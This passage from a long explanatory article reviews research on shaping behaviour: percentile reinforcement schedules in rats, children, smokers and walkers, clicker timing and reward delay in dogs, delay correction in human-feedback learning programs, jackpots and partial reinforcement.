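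A percentile schedule uses only the rank of each attempt, so the 13-second sit earned the same click as the 9-second one. The advantage would have been larger for the longer sit and negative for the short ones. The two kinds of feedback also differ when a learner stops improving. A machine learner's advantages then average zero, while a dog still earns food for half of its sits, which is enough to keep it sitting. (Some methods of training language models similarly score each answer against other answers from the same model.) Ranking also requires a single scale. Seconds and lever presses are easy to put in order, but a trainer who wanted a spin to be both faster and tighter would have to decide how much tightness is worth a given gain in speed.

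### How long the memory should be

The choice of *m* involves a trade-off. A short memory gives a poor picture of what the learner usually does. With *m* = 1 and *w* = 0.5, the dog only has to beat its last sit, so an ordinary sit earns a click whenever it follows an unusually short one. A short memory also restricts the choice of *w*. With four remembered responses, the next one can rank in any of five places, so a trainer can aim to reward 20% or 40% of responses but not 30%.

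A long memory keeps old behaviour in the comparison after the learner's performance has changed. Suppose a dog's sits suddenly lengthen from about 6 seconds to about 12. The criterion reaches the new range after five long sits if the trainer remembers the last nine, but only after 50 if the trainer remembers the last 99. Until then, every sit earns a click, even the shortest of the new ones. A long memory is more dangerous when performance drops. If a tired dog falls back from 12 seconds to 6, it goes unrewarded for five sits with the shorter memory and for 50 with the longer one, and it may stop sitting before it reaches 50.

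Athens, Vollmer and St. Peter Pipkin (2007), in *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, measured how long four students stayed engaged with a task, first without a percentile schedule and then with one. They also varied the schedule's memory, the number of past observations used in the comparison. The schedule worked best with a relatively large memory of 20. Four students are too few to establish a general rule, and a memory of 20 would be unwieldy for a behaviour that researchers can measure only once a day, since replacing the whole record would take almost three weeks.

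### Rats that worked harder for less food

A percentile schedule can make an animal do much more without rewarding it more often. Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993), in *Response acquisition*, put each of 30 rats in a chamber with two levers. The rat could press the left lever any number of times, then had to press the right lever once to end the trial. The left presses in a trial made up a run. At first, a run of any length, even a single press, gave the rat a one-in-three chance of a food pellet at the end of the trial. Most rats made short runs, with an average of about three presses.

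The researchers then set a target of 12 presses and switched to a percentile schedule with a memory of 24 trials, short enough to be fully replaced about four times in a full session. They scored each run by its distance from 12 and compared it only with remembered runs on the same side of the target. A rat whose last 24 runs had all been too short earned a pellet if its new run was closer to 12 than at least 17 of them. If its runs were too long, it earned food for shortening them. Because runs were whole numbers of presses, they could tie, and the researchers settled ties at random. A rat that made the same run on every trial would therefore still get food a third of the time.

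Under this schedule the average run climbed to just over ten presses in about 20 sessions, and 29 of the 30 rats came to make runs near the target. The longer runs earned them no extra food, because about a third of trials ended with a pellet, as before, and each trial now took more presses. With three left presses and one right press per trial, a rat made about 12 presses for each pellet; with ten left presses and one right press, it made 33. Most rats pressed faster, but seldom fast enough to make up the difference. The rats whose progress was most typical finished trials at around half their earlier rate, so they got food less often.

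Two rats show how strong the effect was. One began by cutting its runs to a single press, which got food fastest and with the least effort. After about 15 sessions its runs lengthened anyway, and its food rate fell by almost two-thirds. The other was the only rat that ended up getting more food for less work. Its runs reached 12 presses after ten sessions, shrank, grew again for a while and finally went back to about three, which restored its earlier food supply.

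The rats' behaviour makes sense if we consider each trial separately. Take a rat whose last 24 runs were all three presses long. Another run of three has a one in three chance of earning food, but a run of four is certain to earn it because it is closer to 12 than any of those 24. Once the rat regularly makes runs of four, they earn food only a third of the time, and the rat needs a run of five to be certain of food. Each small improvement raises the rat's chance of food at first, but the advantage disappears as the last 24 runs fill up with equally good ones. Galbicka and colleagues wrote that "prosperity remains ever around the corner, yet never appears." A far-sighted learner would have kept its runs short so that the criterion stayed low.

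Many theories of the time explained an animal's choices by its overall rate of reward, or by the work each reward required. Under these theories, the rats should have kept making short runs. Food was just as unpredictable before the switch, when runs stayed short, so the variability that unpredictable food might cause doesn't seem to explain the long runs. Galbicka and colleagues concluded that overall reward cannot be the fundamental control on behaviour, although they accepted that changing it has systematic effects. They also reported that more than 100 animals had by then learned under schedules like this one, with similar results.

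In the run-by-run records, a rat's next run tended to be shorter after a trial that ended in food and longer after a trial without it. The researchers explain that food strengthens whatever came just before it, here the press on the right lever, so the rat went to that lever sooner on the next trial. Longer runs also took more effort and delayed the food, which is probably why most rats settled a little below 12. Some rats cycled above and below the target, because a rat that overshot began to earn food for shorter runs.

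Variation also mattered, as it does in hand shaping. Rats whose runs had varied more before the switch generally got halfway to the target sooner, with a correlation of −0.51 between variability and time among the 26 quickest. Early variability poorly predicted how soon a rat would settle close to 12. The experiment had no comparison group with a fixed criterion or a human trainer, so it can't show whether a percentile schedule works faster than either.

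### Percentile schedules for people

A year later, in *Shaping in the 21st century*, Galbicka recommended percentile schedules for applied settings. Different trainers would apply the same criterion to the same record, and the criterion would still adjust to each learner. This is attractive in a clinic or school, where several people may work with one child and disagree about what counts as a good attempt.

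Hall, Maynes and Reiss used such a schedule to teach eye contact to six boys with fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability that often leads children to avoid other people's gaze. The schedule determined how long a boy had to hold the therapist's gaze to earn a treat, and five of the six held it for steadily longer. Gannon, Britton and colleagues (2018), in *Improving social gaze behavior in fragile X syndrome*, refined this training and added relaxation exercises. They randomly assigned 20 boys to 320 or 160 practice trials over two days. Six of the ten boys given 320 trials improved significantly during training, compared with three of the ten given 160. The study compared amounts of practice, so it can't show how much the choice of criterion contributed.

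A small experiment on reaction times found no benefit. In *The Efficacy of Reinforcement Schedules and Knowledge of Results*, Bakken (2001) asked 16 psychology students to press a key as soon as they heard a beep, 240 times a day for three days. Five students saw a message of praise when a press was faster than the median of their last 40. Another five saw it only when a press ranked among the fastest 10% of their last 40. After all other presses, both groups saw a message that they were too slow. The remaining six students got no feedback on their speed. Reaction times averaged 215 milliseconds in the first group, 183 in the second and 206 without feedback, but the differences were not statistically significant.

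Bakken blamed the result on one very slow student in the 50% group. With groups this small, a single person can hide a real effect. But the students overall were no faster at the end than at the start, and they may already have been pressing about as fast as they could. A percentile schedule rewards the better part of a learner's variation, which helps only if the learner can repeat what it did, as a dog can repeat a longer sit. A student who was 20 milliseconds faster by luck has learned nothing to repeat. Praise on a screen may also be a weak reinforcer. Bakken proposed adding a group that would see praise equally often but regardless of speed. This would apply Platt's distinction by separating the effect of a selective standard from that of frequent praise.

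### Smokers who cannot reach the fixed standard

Some treatments for addiction pay people for proof of abstinence. For smokers, the proof is a breath sample with less than four parts per million of carbon monoxide, a gas that smoking leaves in the breath. The payments work for many people, but a heavy smoker who never gives a clean sample earns nothing, like a dog that gets no treats because its trainer insists on a full spin from the start.

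In *Shaping smoking cessation using percentile schedules* (2004), Lamb, Morral and colleagues paid 102 smokers for carbon monoxide readings that were low compared with their own recent ones. Depending on the group, a reading had to be at or below the 10th, 30th, 50th or 70th percentile of the smoker's last nine, with the 10th percentile the strictest standard. All four versions gave smokers a realistic chance of payment, and the schedules lowered their carbon monoxide. In a later study of people who were not trying to quit, *Shaping reduced smoking in smokers without cessation plans*, Lamb, Galbicka and colleagues tried using only the last four readings so that the criterion would follow changes more quickly.

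*Shaping Smoking Cessation in Hard-to-Treat Smokers* (2010) compared shaping with the fixed standard. The researchers first divided 146 smokers into 50 who had given at least one clean sample in ten baseline visits and 96 who had given none. Within each group, they randomly assigned some smokers to be paid only for clean samples and others to a plan where they could also earn money for meeting intermediate standards.

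Under the fixed standard, how well smokers did depended heavily on which group they started in. The odds of the outcome were 42 times as high in one group as in the other (confidence interval 5.9 to 307), so the gap was real but its size is very uncertain. With shaping, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. That would be weak evidence on its own, because a study can miss a difference that exists, but smokers who received shaping were also significantly more likely to end up among those who were improving than among those with poor outcomes.

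### Adaptive and fixed goals for daily steps

Walking is easier to study in this way because a pedometer produces a new number every day. Marc Adams and colleagues have run three randomised trials that used a computer rule to set each day's goal at the 60th percentile of the person's last nine days. In the formula, *m* is 9, *w* is 0.4 and *k* is 6, so the goal is the sixth-lowest of the last nine counts. Someone who walked between 1,000 and 11,000 steps a day over that period might have a goal of 5,700 for tomorrow. The main difference from the animal experiments is that people learn the criterion in advance, whereas a rat discovers it only through food. A person who is 300 steps short in the evening can therefore take a short walk to reach the goal.

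This may be why participants met their goals more often than the formula predicts. In the pilot trial, Adams, Sallis and colleagues (2013), in *An Adaptive Physical Activity Intervention for Overweight Adults*, expected people to succeed on about 40% of days, but they succeeded on 58%, with individual rates from 36% to 91%. Ties could also have contributed, because the trial counted equalling the goal as success. A person who walked the same number of steps every day would have met the goal every day.

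The pilot involved 20 inactive, overweight adults over six months. Ten had adaptive goals and earned a dollar each time they met one. The other ten had a fixed goal of 10,000 steps and received monthly payments for uploading their data. After adjustment for personal characteristics, daily steps rose by 2,728 in the adaptive group and 1,598 in the fixed group, but the two groups reached 10,000 steps equally often, on about 22.5% of days. The adaptive group was also paid sooner and received daily messages about its performance, so the pilot could not show whether the goals, the payments or the messages had produced the larger increase.

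Adams, Hurley and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives*. They randomly assigned 96 adults to four groups for 110 days, one group for each combination of the two types of goal and two types of payment. The table gives the average rise in daily steps from the baseline period to the trial.

| Goal | A dollar for each goal met | Monthly payment for taking part |
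|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2,192 | 2,105 |
| Fixed at 10,000 steps | 3,333 | 1,928 |

Fixed goals did slightly better than adaptive ones on these averages, by 482 steps a day, although the difference could easily be chance. The largest rise came from a fixed goal with immediate payment. Paying people for meeting adaptive goals added fewer than 90 steps a day, so the trial gives little support to the idea that percentile-based payment, rather than the percentile-based goal, made people walk more.

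Both groups walked most at the beginning, but daily steps then fell by about 18 a day among people with fixed goals and only about 8 a day among people with adaptive goals. By day 110, the adaptive group was walking 1,030 more steps a day. Adams and colleagues concluded that adaptive goals had outperformed fixed ones, which is true of the end of the trial but not of the four months as a whole. Unlike the rats, whose runs grew over many sessions, the walkers with adaptive goals did not keep improving. When they slowed down, their goals fell too, because each goal was based on their recent record, even when that record was poor.

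The third trial, reported in *Adaptive goals and reinforcement timing to increase physical activity in adults* (Adams, Todd and colleagues, 2022), was much larger and followed 512 adults in Arizona for a year. The goals were in minutes of moderate or vigorous activity, and the fixed goal was 30 minutes. Adaptive goals made people more likely to do at least some activity on a given day, while immediate payment produced a larger increase in the number of minutes. ASU News' *Study finds adaptability, rewards help increase physical activity* (2022) reports the first effect as 50% and the second as about six and a half minutes a day. Adaptive goals with immediate payment increased daily minutes more than either kind of goal with delayed payment. Participants knew which kind of goal and payment they had, but a wrist device measured their activity, so the results did not depend on self-reports.

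The advantage of adaptive goals may depend on how far people start from the fixed one. Participants in the pilot began at around 5,000 steps a day, so a fixed goal of 10,000 meant doubling their count, and adaptive goals came with the larger average rise. In the 2017 trial they began at over 7,000, and the fixed goal did at least as well on average. This comparison is only suggestive because the trials differed in other ways, but it agrees with the results for smokers who had never given a clean sample. *The moderating impact of neighborhood walkability on mHealth interventions* (McEntee, Hurley and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in the Arizona trial, where the advantage of adaptive goals was greatest in neighbourhoods that were hard to walk in and shrank as walkability increased.

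## When the reward arrives: clickers, delay and human reaction time

A percentile schedule identifies a learner's better attempts, but rewarding them helps only if the reward strengthens the right behaviour. That is especially hard in shaping because the improvement that earns the reward is often slight and brief. Suppose a dog learning to spin turns a little farther than usual, then straightens up and sniffs the floor. If the trainer takes two seconds to hand over a treat, the food arrives during the sniffing and may strengthen that instead. The delay matters less with fully trained behaviour, since a dog that has learned to lie on its mat will probably still be there two seconds later.

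*The Effects of Delayed Positive Reinforcement on Learning in Dogs* (Browne, 2015) describes an owner at a New Zealand training club who repeatedly rewarded a dog too late. The dog sat when told to, but had lain down by the time the reward came.

In 1951, Skinner proposed dealing with the delay by signaling first and feeding afterwards. A trainer can sound a clicker faster than they can deliver food, and a dog can hear the click from across a room, even with its back turned.

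### What a click does

Before using a clicker, the trainer pairs its sound with food until the dog looks for food whenever it hears a click. Trainers call this charging the clicker, and they disagree about how many pairings it takes. Skinner recommended about 30 for dogs, while Pryor has suggested that two or three are enough. Many trainers continue to follow every click with food, even an accidental one, so that the click remains a reliable sign of food.

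Researchers and trainers have proposed three accounts of how the click helps. It may itself reinforce behaviour, because the animal has learned to associate it with food. It may mark the moment, because a sudden noise draws the animal's attention to what it has just done and makes that action easier to remember when the food comes. Or it may bridge the delay by connecting the action with the later food.

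These accounts differ on whether a sound should still help learning if it follows mistakes as well as successes. It could still mark the moment or fill the delay, but it would no longer be a better sign of food after one choice than after the other. *Function matters* describes a 1991 experiment by Williams that used this difference. Rats chose between two levers, and food for a correct choice came only after a delay. Some rats heard a tone only after correct choices, while others heard it after every choice, either briefly or for the whole delay. The first group learned in the fewest trials, and the others learned no faster than rats that heard no tone. This result favours the reinforcement account, although other experiments have found that marking both correct and incorrect choices can help.

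In a 1980 experiment by Cronin, pigeons that made a correct choice saw one colour of light immediately and another a minute later, just before food. An incorrect choice produced the same colours in the opposite order, without food. The pigeons began to make more incorrect choices, apparently because these immediately produced the colour that normally came just before food. A trainer who clicks at the wrong moment may likewise teach an animal the wrong behaviour.

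Neither experiment used a clicker, and *Function matters* finds no convincing evidence that clickers reinforce behaviour by themselves in ordinary training. In the closest test, McCall and Burgin (2002) trained 48 horses to press a lever for grain, and half heard a buzzer with the grain. The researchers later used the buzzer alone to reward pressing a flap, and the horses that already associated it with grain pressed more. But horses press both levers and flaps with their noses, so the familiar sound may just have kept an old habit going. The review suggests that a click may instead cue the animal to come and collect food, which would shorten the wait.

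### How much a one-second delay matters

Browne filmed 15 owners, most with puppies, at three clubs and timed the rewards for 405 correct responses to "sit" and "down". Praise came an average of 0.62 seconds after the response. The average delay to food was 0.98 seconds, but Browne timed food from the praise when praise came first, as it usually did, so the full wait for food was often closer to 1.5 seconds. Individual owners' average delays to praise ranged from 0.28 to 1.67 seconds.

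To test whether such delays matter, Browne put dogs one at a time in a pen with two boxes that smelled of food. When a dog put its head into the yellow box, it broke an infrared beam, and a machine beeped and dropped food into a dish. The dogs had already learned that the beep came just before food. A screen hid the researcher so the dogs could not pick up other signals. Browne compared three timings, with 20 dogs for each.

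| Timing | Dogs that learned | Average time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Beep and food at once | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 min 18 s |
| Beep at once, food 1 s later | 8 of 20 (40%) | 29 min 52 s |
| Beep and food both 1 s late | 5 of 20 (25%) | 24 min 38 s |

The differences in how many dogs learned were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.079). Average learning times, which leave out a few dogs that learned, did differ significantly overall. In direct comparisons, the only significant difference was that dogs given immediate food learned faster than dogs given an immediate beep and late food. The results give little support to the idea that the beep made up for the delay. More dogs learned with an immediate beep than with a late one, but that could easily be chance, and the dogs that learned with the immediate beep took slightly longer. Browne suspected that some dogs paid more attention to the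 feeder's noise than to the beep.

The experiment has two other weaknesses. Browne assigned dogs to the three timings in batches as the equipment changed, not at random, and withdrew 51 of the 111 dogs recruited, often because they were distressed or not interested in the food.

Browne then gave immediate food to the 27 dogs that had failed with delayed food, and 13 of them learned. Most of the 13 needed less than ten minutes, after failing in at least two sessions of up to half an hour each. The extra practice may have helped, and no dogs carried on with delayed food for comparison, but such quick success suggests the delay had held them back. Browne noticed that after one second the dogs no longer had their heads in the box, so the food came while they were doing something else.

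Dogs at the clubs often waited longer than a second for food, yet dogs do learn from ordinary training. Browne thought that the owners' movements might be bridging the delay, and filmed 21 owners teaching their dogs new tasks, such as touching a ball on a pole. After 75% of the 287 responses Browne could analyse, the owner first reacted by moving, usually to reach for food or hold it out. The movement came 0.31 seconds after the response on average. In the most common sequence, praise followed about a quarter of a second after the movement, and food came 1.4 seconds after the response. A hand that always moves just before food arrives could work much like a click, though Browne did not test whether the dogs learned from it.

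### Does a clicker speed up training?

If dogs learn from a moving hand, a clicker is hard to test fairly, because a dog in the comparison group gets no click but may still see the trainer reach for the treats.

Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, compared three kinds of reward in three experiments with a total of 254 shelter puppies aged 8 to 22 weeks. Some puppies received only food, some heard a click before the food, and some heard the made-up word "chee" before the food. The researchers excluded puppies that seemed to have had relevant training.

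In the first experiment, the puppies had to sit for longer and longer. Those that received only food learned to sit for significantly longer than those that heard the word. The clicker group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The second experiment tested the common claim that clickers help most at a distance. Puppies learned to touch a cone with their noses while the trainer moved up to almost six metres away. The third tested whether clickers help with precision, by rewarding puppies for touching only certain blocks in a row of five. Neither of these two experiments found a significant difference between the groups.

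These results make a large benefit unlikely under such conditions, but a modest one remains possible. In the second and third experiments, the estimated difference between the clicker and food alone was close to zero, with a margin of error of just over half a standard deviation. In the first experiment, the trainer threw a treat across the pen after every attempt, even a failed one, to bring the puppy back to the starting area. All three groups therefore got some food for sitting too briefly, which may have made it harder for the puppies to tell success from failure.

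Most of the earlier studies that Gilchrist and colleagues review had similar results. Williams and colleagues (2004) trained horses to touch a cone with their noses, and Smith and Davis (2008) did the same with dogs. A clicker did not reduce the number of trials needed in either study. Chiandetti and colleagues (2016) taught 51 dogs to open a bread box, and a click before the food worked no better than the word "bravo" or food alone. When Dorey, Blandina and Udell (2020) taught puppies to stay, food alone worked better than the clicker, but the clicker made no difference when they taught other puppies to wave.

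Smith and Davis found that dogs trained with a clicker kept touching the cone for longer after the food stopped. But these dogs still heard a click for each touch, while the other dogs got nothing. The clicker dogs may have taken longer to notice that the food had stopped.

Two studies of other species found faster learning, but neither isolates the effect of a click. Langbein and colleagues (2007) found that dwarf goats learned to recognise shapes in fewer trials when they heard a tone after correct choices, but these goats also heard a different tone after mistakes. In *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities*, Paredes-Ramos and colleagues (2020) taught 20 piglets to fetch. The ten that heard a click before their food needed fewer trials than the ten that heard a spoken word, but they later made fewer correct choices when picking out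 the right object. No piglets received food alone, so the click may have helped learning or the word may have hindered it.

### Evidence from detection dogs

A later study, *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs* (Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), found clearer benefits in a more demanding task. The researchers trained 28 young Labradors to search a row of boxes for a target smell, then sit and face the right box. For 14 of the dogs, the trainer clicked before throwing a ball as the reward. The other 14 received only the ball.

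The two groups needed similar numbers of trials in every stage except the last, where the dogs worked off the leash and the trainer had to stand about two and a half metres from the boxes. In that stage, the clicker group needed 36 trials on average and the other group 68. In a test afterwards, both groups found the smell about equally often, but the clicker dogs sat closer to the correct box and faced it in 92% of trials, compared with 69% for the others. The clicker thus seems to have improved how precisely the dogs indicated the smell, not how well they detected it. The groups were small, and the same trainer worked with all the dogs and necessarily knew which ones had the clicker.

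The results may differ because a click helps only when food or a toy comes late. Paredes-Ramos and colleagues cite a study in which rats learned a task in about 20 trials when an immediate signal preceded the reward, but needed a median of 580 when the reward came five seconds late with no signal. In the third puppy experiment, food arrived only 1.2 to 1.5 seconds after a correct touch, so a click had little delay to bridge.

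But the first two puppy experiments don't fit this explanation as well. Gilchrist and colleagues measured average waits for food of 2.5 to 4 seconds in those experiments, about as long as the detection dogs waited for their ball (3.1 to 3.7 seconds). Practice may account for part of the difference. Each puppy had at most 50 attempts in a single session, whereas the detection dogs had completed roughly 180 trials before the stage where the clicker made a difference. Visibility may also matter, because a puppy sitting in front of a trainer can watch their hand go to the treat bag, while a dog with its nose at a box and its trainer off to one side may not notice the hand until later. Nobody has tested this by varying the delay and the trainer's visibility separately.

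### Why trainers trust the clicker

Clicker users are much more confident in the method than most of the experiments justify. In the survey that Faunalytics' *Clicker Training For Dogs* summarises, they said that their dogs learned faster and remembered more, and that both dog and owner were more motivated. They had chosen the method and kept using it, so they are not a fair sample of everyone who has tried it.

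Clicker training usually also includes shaping and reward instead of punishment, as *Function matters* points out. An owner who buys a clicker, starts to reward small improvements and stops scolding may see a real change in the dog and credit the clicker. This could also explain why *What's in a Click?* (Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues, 2020) reports a medium-sized benefit after combining six studies. Those studies compared clicker training with a period of no training, so they show that the whole method works but not that the click adds anything to the food.

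A clicker may also help the trainer. Feng and colleagues (2018) asked owners to teach their dogs six behaviours. Owners with clickers found one behaviour, touching a target with the nose, easier to teach than owners without them did, but the two groups reported no difference for the other five. The study did not measure how well the dogs learned. *Effect of Attentional Bias on the 3D Rotated Objects Recognition Ability* cites a study that found no effect of clickers on learning, but used one for a practical reason, since the dogs had to touch a target far from the owner who held the food.

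### How a program can correct for delay

A trainer can't tell a dog that a treat is for something it did a second ago, so the trainer uses a click to mark the action as it happens. A computer program that records its actions doesn't need a click in the same way, because it can apply a late reward to an earlier action.

The first researchers to apply clicker training to machines stayed close to the way it is used with animals. In *Robotic clicker training* (2002), Kaplan and colleagues adapted it to teach unusual actions and sequences to AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot pet. *Integrated Learning for Interactive Synthetic Characters*, published the same year by Blumberg and colleagues, presented an animated dog that people could train with a clicker to perform actions in response to sounds.

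Later systems mostly replaced the clicker with buttons that send a number directly to the program. The person still has to see what happened, judge it and press the button, which usually takes about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. The wheeled robot in that study, a TurtleBot, chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it would take 6 to 24 more actions before feedback on a given action arrived.

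Programs can correct for this by spreading the credit evenly over a window of time. In this study, TAMER divided it among the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the button press. Programs can also shift the credit back by a fixed number of steps, as COACH did by six steps, or 0.198 seconds. Or they can keep a decaying trace, which gives the most credit to the latest action and less to each earlier one. With a decay rate of λ, an action *n* steps further back gets λⁿ times as much credit. COACH combined a trace with the shift and used a λ of 0.95 for ordinary feedback.

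Suppose the robot takes one particularly good action at time zero, and the trainer presses the button 15 steps (0.495 seconds) later.

| Correction | Where the credit goes | Share for the good action |
|---|---|---|
| None | The action under way at the press | 0% |
| Window of 0.2 to 0.8 s | 18 actions, from 0.30 s before the good one to 0.26 s after it | 5.6% |
| Shift of 6 steps | One action, 0.30 s after the good one | 0% |
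| Shift of 6 steps, then a trace with λ = 0.95 | That action and everything before it, in decreasing amounts | About 3% |

The last figure is for a robot that has been running for some time. The action nine steps after the good one gets a weight of 1, so the good action gets 0.95⁹, or 0.63. The weights add up to about 20, so the good action gets roughly 3% of the total.

Each 33-millisecond action gets only 3% or 5.6% of the credit, but robots rarely do anything useful in a single action. A robot that turns towards a ball for half a second takes about 15 consecutive turning actions, and the window or trace will cover many of them. Repetition also helps, because over many button presses the good action regularly gets a share of the credit, while the actions around it vary. A brief improvement is harder to reward, as it is with a dog, because most of the credit goes to the actions around it.

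Simulations in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* show why a program may need a trace. In one task, a program had to cross a grid and received feedback only when it reached the goal or stepped on a forbidden square. COACH did poorly when it credited only the latest action. With a trace, at a λ of 0.9, it learned to behave reasonably, though more slowly than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

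A slower decay lets a trainer reward a whole sequence at once. For its largest reward, the TurtleBot used a λ of 0.9999, so an action from a minute earlier still got 83% as much credit as the latest one. The trainer used a ball to lead the robot to a cylinder, then gave this reward for the entire trip. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER, whose window covered only a fraction of a second, failed to learn from this method. But a long trace is poorly suited to shaping a small improvement, because the actions that led up to the improvement get almost as much credit as the improvement itself.

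Any fixed correction also depends on the trainer's speed. The owner in Browne's study who took 1.67 seconds on average to praise the dog would have been much too slow for TAMER's window. Pressing a button may be quicker than praising a dog, but people's speeds will still differ, and the same person may slow down when tired or unsure.

A dog also sees much more of its trainer than a program that receives only button presses. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to give a program some of this information. They recorded the faces of museum visitors who were using buttons to train a program to play a Mario video game. They then built a model to predict the visitors' feedback from their expressions, and found in simulation that a program could learn from these predictions alone. This could let people train a program without pressing buttons,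 though a smile also takes time, and that delay would need its own correction.

### Feedback that comes before the action

All these corrections assume that feedback refers to something the learner has already done. People sometimes give it early, as when an owner says "good dog" before the dog has finished sitting. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that people training a simulated robot also used rewards to guide what it would do next.

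Early feedback is worse than late feedback for a program that corrects for delay. If a trainer presses the button 0.1 seconds before the good action, TAMER's window will cover the period from 0.9 to 0.3 seconds before the action. The good action will get no credit, and the program will learn to repeat whatever came earlier. A longer window would not help, because it only extends backwards from the press. Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate way to suggest the next action, so that rewards could be used to judge the last one. Li and colleagues report that the program then performed better than it had with reward alone.

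## How much reward to give: bonuses, thinning and the learner's expectations

A trainer who has set a criterion and can mark the right moment still has to decide how much food to give and how often. Both choices are separate from the criterion. If the criterion is four paws on the mat, the trainer can give one treat or ten, either every time the animal meets it or one time in three.

Most trainers keep rewards small. Pryor, in *Don't Shoot the Dog*, advises giving as little as the animal will work for, because it finishes small pieces quickly and stays hungry for longer. When a keeper at the National Zoo in Washington complained that a panda was learning slowly, Pryor found that the keeper was giving it a whole carrot each time, which took so long to eat that the panda earned only three rewards in 15 minutes. Harder tasks may need larger rewards. Whales at Sea Life Park refused to leap 22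 feet straight up for the usual two small fish and did it only for a large mackerel.

Feuerbacher, Stone and Friedel (2022), in *Give the Dog a Big Bone*, measured how much work dogs would do for one reward before they gave up. The limit was nearly twice as high for large portions of food as for small ones, and adding praise made no difference. They suggest rewarding short sequences of behaviour with small treats and long sequences with larger ones.

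### Jackpots

A jackpot is a surprise reward much larger than usual, perhaps ten times as large. Pryor recommends it for sudden breakthroughs. One trainer Pryor knew would leap off a young horse when it first managed a difficult manoeuvre, remove its saddle and bridle, and turn it loose in the ring. Pryor also thinks a jackpot can revive an animal that has stopped trying. A dolphin called Hou had done nothing for 20 minutes when its trainer tossed it two fish it hadn't earned. Hou became active again and soon made a movement that the trainer could reward.

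In *An experimental analysis of jackpot reinforcers*, Kuroda, Roca and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in five experiments with rats and pigeons. In one, they gave rats unusually good food after a trained response had died out, much as Hou's trainer had done, to see whether the response would return. In another, they gave pigeons an unusually large amount of food when the birds had almost stopped responding. The other experiments tested whether jackpots increased steady responding or made behaviour harder to disrupt. In every experiment, the jackpots either had no effect or affected individual animals inconsistently.

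An earlier study, *An experimental analysis of jackpotting* (Kuroda, 2009), suggests one reason. Pigeons usually got one second at a food hopper in front of them, but occasionally got seven seconds at a second hopper behind them. The larger reward sometimes reduced pecking, and the birds put their heads into the rear hopper instead. The jackpot may have reinforced checking for food more than the pecking that earned it.

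*The effects of jackpots on responding and choice in two domestic dogs* (Muir, 2010) reports similar behaviour. Each dog earned one treat whenever it touched a yellow ball with its nose, except that one touch in each one-minute session earned five or ten. These jackpots did not clearly change how fast the dogs touched the ball, but both dogs checked the empty bowl more often. After their first jackpot, they approached the ball more slowly and seemed startled when they touched it. Each dog also walked out of one session during the first round of jackpots.

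The jackpots did affect which of two targets the dogs chose. Muir put two blue discs on a wall and gave ten treats for one touch of a particular disc, then one treat for each of the next eight touches, whichever disc the dog chose. Both dogs shifted towards the disc that had earned the jackpot. Stitch, a beagle cross with almost no training, had been touching the right-hand disc three to eight times out of eight, but by the end of the first phase with jackpots on the left, it touched that disc no more than twice. When Muir moved the jackpot to the right, Stitch's choices shifted back only modestly. If this is typical, a jackpot for a half-finished behaviour could make it harder to move the dog on to the next step, but two dogs are too few to establish that.

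In a student poster, *Effectiveness of a Jackpot to Decrease Session Time for Discrete Trials*, Gavin and Berenbaum (2018) timed dogs over 20 trials of a simple task. A jackpot at the end of the session made the dogs no faster than one in the middle. Giving jackpots more often significantly slowed them, even excluding the time they spent eating.

None of these experiments gave a jackpot for a breakthrough during shaping, which is the use Pryor recommends first. Muir gave the dogs their jackpots 20 to 30 seconds into each session, however well they had touched the ball. The evidence therefore counts against jackpots as a general way to increase motivation, but it is little help in judging whether one well-timed jackpot can fix a new movement in an animal's memory.

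Announcing a jackpot in advance may be a mistake. In *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios*, monkeys saw a signal for the size of the reward before they attempted a task. They did worse when the signal indicated a rare and very large reward. One monkey's success rate was 14.3% lower than for an ordinary large reward. An equally rare signal for the ordinary large reward produced only a small drop that could have been chance, so rarity alone did not explain the effect.

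### Rewarding less often after mastery

Trainers often thin rewards once an animal has mastered a behaviour, which means giving food only some of the time. Pryor recommends doing this unpredictably, so that the animal keeps trying when no reward comes. In Pryor's analogy, the owner of an unreliable old car may turn the key for half an hour, while someone whose new car always starts will call the garage after a few failures. Pryor makes an exception for tasks where the animal must choose correctly, such as picking out the object its owner has handled, because the animal could not tell an unrewarded right choice from a wrong one.

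Laboratory experiments going back to the 1930s support part of this advice. Animals that have earned food only some of the time often keep responding for longer after the food stops. One explanation is that they take longer to notice the change. A dog that has earned food on a random quarter of its attempts will go unrewarded for any given ten attempts in a row about 6% of the time, so it is used to runs of failures. A dog that has always earned food can detect the change on its first unrewarded attempt.

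But Bailey teaches that behaviour becomes more persistent the more often a trainer reinforces it. This advice draws on behavioural momentum, a theory by the psychologist John Nevin that compares a history of reinforcement to the mass of a moving object. The two views partly concern different tests of persistence, one in which all food stops and one in which the animal is distracted. Stopping all food is a much bigger change for an animal that is used to constant food, whereas a distraction leaves the food supply as it was. A trainer who wants a dog to keep lying down while visitors arrive may therefore need to reward it differently from one who plans to stop carrying treats.

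There is little evidence from dog training itself. In *Partial rewarding during clicker training does not improve naïve dogs' learning speed* (2020), Cimarelli, Schoesswender and colleagues taught 30 pet dogs to put both front paws on a board. They gave half the dogs food after every click and the others after 60% of clicks. The median number of clicks needed to learn this was 39.5 with constant food and 32.5 with partial food, but the difference was not significant, and individual dogs needed anything from 8 to 194.

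The researchers also tested the dogs' mood. They had taught the dogs that a bowl on one side of the room always held food and a bowl on the other side was always empty. After a clicker session, they put the bowl between the two places and timed how quickly each dog approached it. Dogs in the partial-food group were slower, which the researchers interpret as pessimism, but the difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for each dog's running speed. The trainer also had to check a list before feeding the partial-food group, so a longer wait for food may have added to any frustration.

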